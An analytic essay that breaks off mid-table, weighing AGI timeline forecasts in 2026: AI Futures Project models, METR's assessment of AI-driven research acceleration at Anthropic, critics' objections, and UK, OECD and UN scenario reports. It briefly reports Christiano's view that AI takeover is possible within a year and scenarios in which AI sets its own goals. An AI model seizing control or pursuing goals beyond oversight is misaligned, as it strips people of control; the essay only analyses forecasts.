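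The evidence on the doubling time is weak. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to three and a half months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Some of the apparent growth may come from comparing different people and different averages, since the 1.25 is the median among 30 especially heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent and the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. Both figures also reflect the impressions of people who work for an AI company, so the estimate isn't wholly independent of the executives.

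Faster coding doesn't speed up research by the same factor, either. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) uses the formula

Y = q_n^β · q_o^(1−β)

where Y is research output, q_n and q_o are the amounts of coding and other work, and β is the share of time spent on coding. If researchers spend half their time coding and produce four times as much code, but get no faster at anything else, their output only doubles. This doesn't change when coding becomes fully automatic, but it does limit how much early coding tools can hasten that date and the later milestones.

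The other new input is the revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project extrapolates that relationship to the revenue it would expect of a company that had just built an AC. Revenue is easy to measure, but nobody knows what revenue an AC implies, and revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

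The forecasters combined the three methods, with the most weight on uplift, and then adjusted the results by judgement.

| AC median | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10% to 90% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid 2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid 2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

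The August dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Earlier updates were unclear about this, though some forecasters were already assuming it. For any who weren't, adopting the assumption in August would by itself have made their dates somewhat earlier.

Kokotajlo was struck that his three methods gave nearly the same AC date, which made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the project concedes that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's result before setting his own uplift inputs. Kokotajlo also cites the match with the scenario in *AI 2027*, but this evidence has the same weakness because he helped write the scenario.

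Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same model and data, but their forecasts were still more than two years apart in August. Part of the difference comes from Lifland's adjustment for unknown errors and for the risk that companies run short of good training data. He made a similar adjustment in 2025 and now thinks it made his forecast more accurate. Kokotajlo set his AC date only one month earlier than the model's because he knew of no argument strong enough to justify a larger change.

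## Evidence from inside a company: METR's Anthropic assessment and the revisions of November 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project still had to judge from outside how much AI speeds up AI research. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks with the company's internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. Within two weeks several well-known forecasters had moved their AGI dates much earlier. Others kept later dates, and one writer who had at first endorsed the finding later disagreed with much of it.

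### What METR saw and what Anthropic redacted

METR's team did the work of about two and a half full-time people between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined company figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also examined Anthropic's own analyses of AI speed-up and its forecasts for a future model, according to a passage of the report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR worked only from records and interviews. It neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

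The scores of unreleased models were still very useful. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR could use the day most employees got access. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out an argument that public models alone would allow, that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. He reports that including them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

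Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend but not most of METR's reasons for thinking AI caused it. Even full publication might not settle whether AI did, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

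METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies later if it criticizes redactions. Which way these pressures would push the estimate is unclear. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and might have welcomed evidence of fast progress, but it had published a lower figure than METR's in its own August report.

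That August report had described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story, that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

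### The estimate of a doubling

METR compared the current rate of improvement with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly using AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Current rate divided by the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2; anything from 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
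| AECI scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Scores of models from all developers | 1.4 |

The last row matters most for the dates. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for it. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the old trend too flat and the recent change too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do, which would make the other companies' models a poor comparison. If the first explanation is right, the true figure is probably nearer 1.4, which is much less surprising.

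METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. The public evidence for the 80% is thin. dprkay (2026), a LessWrong commenter, points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor. Another favored an explanation that Anthropic redacted, which is labelled only as a factor other than AI.

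Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) offers another explanation. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But developers began releasing these models in 2024, so METR's baseline already includes much of the models' effect. Reasoning models therefore explain a longer-run acceleration better than one that began after October 2025.

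The shape of the trend is also uncertain. dprkay redrew the AECI graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one, also fits well. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. If so, the average for the year is lower than METR's figure, but the pace is still rising, which would make the forecast dates earlier.

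The doubling applies to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR reports that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) emphasizes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Most of METR's analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

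### From faster models to faster researchers

Researchers must work far more than twice as fast to double the pace of model improvement. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the Anthropic assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms, which make each unit of compute go further. Suppose that algorithms normally supply a share s of the improvement, and that training compute keeps growing at its usual rate. To double the total, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor k such that

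(1 − s) + s·k = 2, so k = 1 + 1/s.

If s is one half, k is 3, and if s is two thirds, k is 2.5. Cotra estimates that k is between 2.5 and 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally, so that algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experimental compute stays on its usual trend, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, keeping up the new pace takes more labor every month. Cotra estimates that the speedup requires roughly 10 times as much labor, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

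This means that every researcher does everything ten times faster, including thinking, reading and writing. It differs from having ten times as many staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Ryan Greenblatt calls such a speed-up *serial labor acceleration* in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He thought at the time that even a fourfold acceleration was very unlikely, but in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's estimate.

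Cotra concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) separately found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning line. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

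### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

Five days after the assessment came out, Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast and named METR's report as the biggest single influence on it. They first separated AI's part of the acceleration from the rest. Attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's benchmark estimate to AI gives a speed-up of 1.72, and taking 80% of a full doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7, which they say is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

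Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. A rough calculation shows why. A coding uplift of 2 in August, growing at the pace Kokotajlo assumed, reaches about 2.5 by November. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, total output rises by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6. Under Cotra's assumptions, that speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.26 and the improvement of models by only 13% to 17%. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

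Lifland and colleagues don't know where the model went wrong. They think one of the likeliest places is its treatment of coding by systems close to an Automated Coder, but they describe the analysis as highly preliminary. Meanwhile, they estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in several other ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
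| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the labor uplift that staff report | mid 2028 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | some time in 2027, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration |

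The February date comes from runs in which AI is already about as good as a median researcher at choosing experiments. The dates move later when the runs must also show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because acceleration in those runs grows more slowly than in most runs that match November alone.

These methods agree fairly well, but most depend on METR's estimate, data from Anthropic, or both. If METR's figure is too high, several of the dates are too early. Some of the simple extrapolations may instead give dates that are too late, because they leave out any further speed-up from automation.

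A more specific weakness of the filtered model is that it takes the 1.7 as given, although the unfiltered model gave such a speed-up a very low probability. Moving from a 4% chance to 50% requires evidence that is 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. It is hard to treat METR's report as evidence that strong, because METR would not be surprised by a total of 1.3. The forecasters had always allowed for errors in their model, so their real starting point was surely higher than 4%. Still, a more cautious update would have mixed the filtered runs with some of the slower ones.

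All of the project's forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, their version of AGI, will arrive before 2028. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone than SAR, was January 2030 in August, so it has moved at least two years earlier in three months. An executive who still predicts AGI in 2030 is now more conservative than some of the independent forecasters.

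### Other forecasters who moved

Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, gave three days of talks after the report and then discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the conversation in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. His takeover warning describes a possible outcome rather than a median date, but it only makes sense if extremely capable AI could arrive in 2027.

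Patel announced a revised forecast on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, where it has gone from school competitions to famous open problems. This evidence is public, so Patel's revision depends less on redacted data than the others do. But proofs are unusually easy to check, and only parts of AI research are. A program can test whether a training method lowers a model's error rate, but not whether a research direction is worth a year of work.

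Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on research automation and found that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project's third method uses the same kind of data, so the two results amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months. Anthropic had given a figure of at least 1.5 for the speed-up about six weeks before METR's report. On this view, the dates jumped in November because forecasters had given the companies' statements too little weight.

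### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog *Beyond Imitation*, first published an explanation of the METR report that largely supported it. On 22 November, Tadepalli (2026) withdrew much of that support in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*.

The first objection concerns the step from automated AI research to AGI. METR measured progress toward AI that does AI research. People with late dates often accept that such AI may come soon, but expect it to get stuck afterwards because it lacks data from other fields, such as records of how lawyers or managers do their jobs well. Nothing in METR's report should change their minds. The AI Futures Project thinks getting from SAR to TED-AI mostly takes more AI research, and Mowshowitz agrees that one would quickly lead to the other. Their argument depends on what superhuman researchers could do, and nobody has observed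 any yet. Tadepalli finds the data bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the question.

Of the objections, this one seems to matter most for AGI dates. It doesn't change the SAR forecast, but it removes part of the reason for expecting TED-AI within months of SAR. If the LEAP panelists believe in some such bottleneck, that would also help explain their late AGI date.

Next, Tadepalli argues that METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute. Anthropic may also have given its researchers more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

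L^0.55 · C^0.45

where L is research labor and C is experimental compute. If experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, this model predicts that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

There is also good reason to expect such growth, because compute for testing ideas becomes more valuable when researchers produce more of them. A company with productive AI tools therefore has a strong incentive to buy more compute. Cotra's calculation and Tadepalli's earlier one had both assumed that compute stayed on trend. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli calculates that AI's direct share of the acceleration drops below half if compute grew in proportion to the labor that AI added. The formula helps explain why, since labor supplies 55% of the combined effect when L and C grow together, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

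Whether this lowers AI's share depends partly on how causes are counted. If Anthropic bought the compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still caused the whole increase indirectly. The role of compute matters more for forecasts. A company can give all its staff a better AI model almost at once, but it has to pay for experimental compute and wait for chips and data centers, so it can't keep doubling the supply at will. An acceleration that depends on both better AI and more compute should therefore compound more slowly than in Cotra's naive extrapolation.

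The third objection is that the reported speed-ups are too large to believe. The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra and Tadepalli both used them to check that AI could account for the acceleration. In the earlier explanation, Tadepalli put a serial labor acceleration of 7 into Greenblatt's model and got an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.6, close to the AI Futures Project's figure.

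Tadepalli then asked what else a factor of 7 would imply. In the formula, multiplying labor by 7 multiplies software progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Losing 91% of experimental compute would divide it by about the same amount. So if the factor were 7, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of that compute to losing its frontier models. By a similar calculation, it should prefer to fire 98% of its researchers. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept either trade.

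OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind. The median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Both answers imply a serial labor acceleration of only about 1.3 and an overall speed-up of 1.10 to 1.12. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly higher.

The trade-off question is better than asking for a multiple, because it makes people think about what they would lose. But it compares the newest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. The answers are also still opinions, and they come from a different company.

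Other evidence suggests that 12 is too high and 1.3 may be too low:

- In a poll of 130 Anthropic researchers in March, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier staff survey by the company, criticized its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.
- In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People can do a task faster without the task being worth much.
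- Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa inferred that researchers' output had more than doubled, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed, and Anthropic itself says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain.
- METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a small experiment that doesn't rely on opinions. It randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8.

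The experiment compares two models released in the same year, so the gain over working without AI should be larger. However, making a script run faster has one number to improve, which suits AI very well. Applying the 1.8 figure to a whole research job would be a mistake, because that job also includes meetings, half-formed ideas and waits for results.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which caught up on public benchmarks with its newest Gemini models after many observers had dismissed it. Its reported research automation looks more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI that speeds up research were now decisive, the companies with the best internal models should be extending their lead. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on internal models. A company could also catch up by spending more, even while AI helps its rivals, so this evidence is weaker than the rest.

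Tadepalli finds the revisions suspiciously one-sided and thinks people are updating too quickly. Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people should have updated months earlier. Both could be right about different people, since a forecaster who ignored the earlier signs may well overreact when one report persuades them.

### Those who kept later dates

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Patel published on 27 November, three weeks after METR's report. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Full automation is a wider milestone than TED-AI if it includes physical work, in which case the gap between Erdil's 2040 and the AI Futures Project's dates overstates their disagreement. The 20% is easier to compare with the project's 35% to 65% chance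 of TED-AI before 2028, and it is well below that range even though it covers one more year. Someone who holds Erdil's view still has good reason to prepare for AGI this decade.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how much such dates tell us. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day as the AI Futures Project's forecast, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they don't assume that this automation will lead to superintelligence, and they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability. A hospital, for example, might need years to change its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes before it could use a system that had already outperformed its doctors in tests.

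That argument is more about the effects of AGI than its arrival, so it is compatible with an early date for TED-AI. Their other main point, which does bear on the date, is that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's doubling comes from tasks with checkable answers. If open-ended work improves much more slowly, Anthropic's benchmark scores could keep rising at the new pace while AGI, which has to do both kinds, stays many years away.

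## Government reports: from open disagreement to rapid-progress scenarios

Governments have also come to take early AGI more seriously, though their reports almost never name a year for it. In May 2024, experts disagreed in the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), on whether AI would advance slowly or extremely rapidly. In three of the five futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030. Neither report gives a median date, so the gap with AI executives' forecasts can't be measured in years. Readers have to judge how government views have changed from which futures the writers include, how likely they say those futures are, and what evidence they cite.

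### Why officials avoid dates

The UK came closest to giving dates in October 2023, shortly before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Its Government Office for Science collected other people's estimates in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). Surveys from 2011 to 2022 had given dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. The experts the office consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070 for a first form of AGI, and some said it would never come. Several people at the leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, between 2028 and 2033.

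The survey years are for a 50% chance of AGI, while the company staff only called AGI possible, so the apparent gap of at least seven years doesn't show that they disagreed. Mara, who gave AGI a 10% chance by 2028, could have agreed with the staff while keeping her median date of 2045.

The office didn't choose a date from this range. It called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" because a forecast may leave out regulation, public acceptance and the effects of combining AI systems. It was also wary of industry forecasts because many experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and independent experts generally couldn't examine the systems. The office thought the AGI threshold mattered less than what a particular system could do, since a model could be disruptive or dangerous without reaching it. It gave policymakers much the same advice in 2026.

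International reports also need agreement among experts with conflicting views. Seventy-five experts contributed to the 2024 report, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Paul Christiano and Arvind Narayanan were both senior advisers. By November 2026, Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within a year, while Narayanan was arguing that people and organizations would determine how quickly AI had effects. It is hard to imagine them agreeing on a single date for AGI.

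### The international report, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 document was the interim edition of what is now the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. According to DSIT's text, different experts supported the possibility of AI "advancing slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". Some thought a slowdown "by far most likely", and others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely".

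The experts disagreed mainly about whether *scaling*, or training models with ever more computing power and data, would be enough. Some thought that past scaling had produced real advances in reasoning, and that much more compute, perhaps with some moderate new ideas, could lead to AI that performs at a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks. Others thought that current systems lacked causal reasoning, common sense, flexible models of the world and the ability to form abstractions from a few examples. If they were right, AI would need conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and could take many years. The report endorsed neither view and noted that both could be partly right, since models could reason worse than most people and still improve with every generation.

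The report gave more specific dates for its projections of compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and algorithms had become 1.5 to 3 times as efficient each year. If those trends continued, some models at the end of 2026 would use 40 to 100 times as much compute as the largest of 2023, with methods 3 to 20 times as efficient. Together, these gains would amount to 120 to 2,000 times as much effective compute.

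Obstacles included a possible shortage of text to train on and the three to five years it takes to build a chip factory. One company had bought a data center with a 960-megawatt power supply, enough for a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's, but a few more years of growth would require more power than that. Even a perfect forecast of compute wouldn't have given a date for AGI, because there was no agreed way to predict how fast capabilities would advance.

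The first full edition followed in January 2025, with 96 contributors. *U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the edition included a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3 on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts had thought "out of reach". Sceptics had said that scaling alone wouldn't provide abilities such as abstraction, so the result was some evidence against their view. But it was only one benchmark, and the interim edition had warned that high scores on such tests may not carry over to real work.

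Before the next annual edition was due, the team published a shorter "Key Update". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for one report a year. This judgement is about the pace of recent progress and doesn't commit them to any view of when AGI will arrive.

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. Its main statement on the future, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, is that between now and 2030 "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", "continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically". The 2024 report had described what various experts believed, whereas the 2026 edition itself called all of these outcomes plausible and gave a time frame. The middle option was also no longer moderate progress, but progress at the current rate, which was already fast.

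But these words alone don't show that the writers expected AGI sooner than before. "Accelerate dramatically" is no stronger than "extremely rapidly", and the new wording explicitly allows for a plateau. The writers went only slightly further when they called current trends "consistent with continued improvement".

The scenarios in the 2026 edition show a clearer change. They draw on a working paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins lists the four:

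- Progress stalls, and AI remains unreliable.
- Progress slows, and AI becomes a useful assistant that still struggles to learn and to act on its own.
- Progress continues rapidly, and AI becomes an expert collaborator that does professional tasks with little supervision.
- Progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at the cognitive tasks in remote work and pursues broad strategic goals by itself.

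The last of these is close to the usual meaning of AGI. In 2024 human-level AI had appeared, without a date, as something some researchers thought scaling could lead to. By 2026 it was one of four plausible outcomes for 2030. Hobbs and colleagues based the scenarios on expert opinion and a trial version of the OECD's indicators of AI capability. The paper doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

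### The UK's two sets of scenarios

The UK has published two sets of scenarios for 2030, and the shared year makes them easier to compare. The first is in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The office developed it for the 2023 summit, dated the full version January 2024 and published it in April 2025. The second set came out on 15 June 2026. Each set has five scenarios, with AI's capability in 2030 scored from 1 to 5.

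| | 2023 set | 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest capability (score of 1) | Gradual improvement; AI responds to requests under human oversight | AI writes nearly all code and, in fields with checkable answers, completes tasks that take an experienced person days |
| Highest capability (score of 5) | "Initial AGI" that acts without human input, improves itself and sets its own goals | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
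| Scenarios with a score of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The office merged its two most advanced scenarios because they overlapped, and it redefined both ends of the scale, so counting only the top scores would misleadingly suggest that it had become less bullish. The bottom of the scale rose a great deal. The office renamed "AI Disappoints" as "Slow Burn", partly to reflect that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". In both slow scenarios from 2026, progress slows only after 2028, so even the pessimistic futures include more than two further years of fast improvement.

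Three of the UK government's five 2026 scenarios include AGI by 2030 under the definition in the document's glossary, but at most one does under a definition the office cites in an annex. The glossary defines AGI as human-level or better performance across *most* cognitive tasks. The fastest scenario, "Take-Off", meets that definition, and so do the two middle scenarios, in which AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. The annex definition requires AI to do *any* cognitive task a person can, and only Take-Off could meet it.

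### What counts as continued progress

The Government Office for Science sorts its June 2026 scenarios into three trajectories, by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. It places AI that can automate most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030 in the middle trajectory, where progress continues. In February, Hobbs and colleagues had put AI that matches people at remote work by 2030 in their fastest scenario, where progress accelerates.

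Definitions explain some of this difference. In the UK's middle trajectory, people still give AI its high-level direction, while in the OECD's fastest scenario, AI pursues broad goals by itself. But the descriptions overlap enough to suggest that officials now see the existing trend as steeper.

The UK's slow trajectory has AI completing tasks of several days by 2030, but METR's November 2026 update already put the newest models at about a working week. The middle trajectory requires tasks of a month or longer. Going from a working week (40 hours) to a working month (167 hours) takes about two doublings, which would happen by mid-2027 at METR's latest pace, or by early 2028 at one doubling every seven months. If METR's figure is for a 50% success rate, as its headline horizons are, requiring 80% would add another two or two and a half doublings. Even at the slower pace, AI would then be completing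 month-long tasks by about the middle of 2029.

The most easily measured part of the middle trajectory now looks conservative. That doesn't mean the whole scenario will arrive early, because it also involves AI that can maintain working relationships and automate most remote jobs, and METR's tasks barely test either.

Take-Off has aged in a similar way. In that scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 onwards, which is roughly the milestone the AI Futures Project calls TED-AI. In November 2026, the project's forecasters gave that milestone chances ranging from 35% to 65% of arriving before 2028. At least one of them therefore thought it would probably arrive earlier than in Take-Off, the government's fastest scenario.

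### Benchmarks, surveys and company statements

The evidence behind official reports has shifted from opinions toward measurements. In 2023 the office relied on interviews and published surveys to discuss when AGI might arrive. Its 2026 evidence on capability comes mostly from benchmarks, trends in computing power and company material, with METR's time horizon featured prominently. A UN panel of 40 scientists cites similar evidence in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published on 1 July 2026. It described progress as "rapid, and in some areas accelerating", and cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI could complete doubled every four to seven months.

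The UK document gives two very different growth rates for the horizon. In the introduction, the office writes that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or about one every three months. In the capability annex, it writes that the horizon doubles about every seven months, which would have brought it to only about 40 minutes by February 2026. The slower rate comes from METR's 2025 paper and covers a longer period. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, but even the bottom of its range, 5.3 hours, implies a doubling in less than four months. A policymaker who extrapolated from the annex would get much later dates than one who used the introduction.

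The office warns that METR measures structured work with checkable answers, and that the office's own high-capability scenarios also rest on other sources and expert judgement.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which helped develop the 2026 scenarios, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in 2025. According to the Government Office for Science, the report covers more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI to outside tools, which the institute sorted into five levels of autonomy. Earlier finance interfaces mostly let AI read and analyse data, but new ones increasingly let it transfer assets and make trades. This is evidence of how much freedom people give AI, but it has little bearing on when AI will match people.

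Company leaders' statements have a smaller role. The office cites an essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as evidence that the companies are confident they know how to build AGI, and adds that experts disagree about what it would take. But company views can also enter through the people officials consult. The outside experts who reviewed or advised on the 2026 scenarios included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and many academics. The office's project team doesn't say how much any of them influenced the result.

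The official reports aren't independent of each other. Bengio chairs the international report and co-chairs the UN panel. Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, sat on the international report's advisory panel in 2024 and wrote the foreword to the 2026 scenarios. Hamish Hobbs, the first author of the OECD paper, was one of the outside experts for those scenarios. Because the reports share so many people and rely so heavily on METR, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

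### Possible, likely and urgent

Including a scenario is a much weaker claim than forecasting it. The Government Office for Science treated estimates of likelihood as out of scope for its 2026 work. For its first set of scenarios, experts voted on a shortlist of 13 combinations and kept the five they considered most diverse and informative. A fast scenario could be chosen because it was useful for testing policies, even if most voters thought it improbable. An outcome that appears in three of the five scenarios therefore doesn't necessarily have a 60% chance of happening.

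The office predicts that AI will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030, and that close to human-level performance is likely in certain strategic fields within the next few years. For AGI, it gives only conditions. AGI could come before 2030 if current methods keep scaling quickly enough, for example because developers find good training signals for work that is hard to check. It could come much later if the design of today's models has fundamental limits. The international report of 2024 described largely the same dispute, but without attaching a year.

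Politicians' remarks are a poor guide to what these experts expect. When the UN panel's report came out, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). The panel's mandate is to inform policy, not prescribe it, and its report doesn't represent the UN's official position. Guterres's appeal would also make sense even if AGI were not near, because the panel describes harms that AI is already causing.

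Scenarios can also turn into assumptions as other officials use them. The UK's health department adapted the 2026 set for its own planning and kept only the three scenarios with the most capable AI. It treated high capability as a baseline and asked how the health service would deploy, govern and benefit from it. Those three scenarios are probably the most useful for finding weak points in a health plan, but staff who see only the department's version would not learn that the original set included two in which progress slows.

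## Company leaders: dates kept, moved and redefined

Unlike government reports, company leaders kept naming years for AGI. Since 2023, Shane Legg has kept the same date, Elon Musk has moved his later, Demis Hassabis has moved his earlier, and Sam Altman has mostly switched from predicting AGI to predicting a narrower milestone. Dario Amodei's record is a mix of these. Altman runs OpenAI, Amodei runs Anthropic, Musk founded xAI, and Hassabis and Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google.

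| Leader | Early statement | Latest statement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
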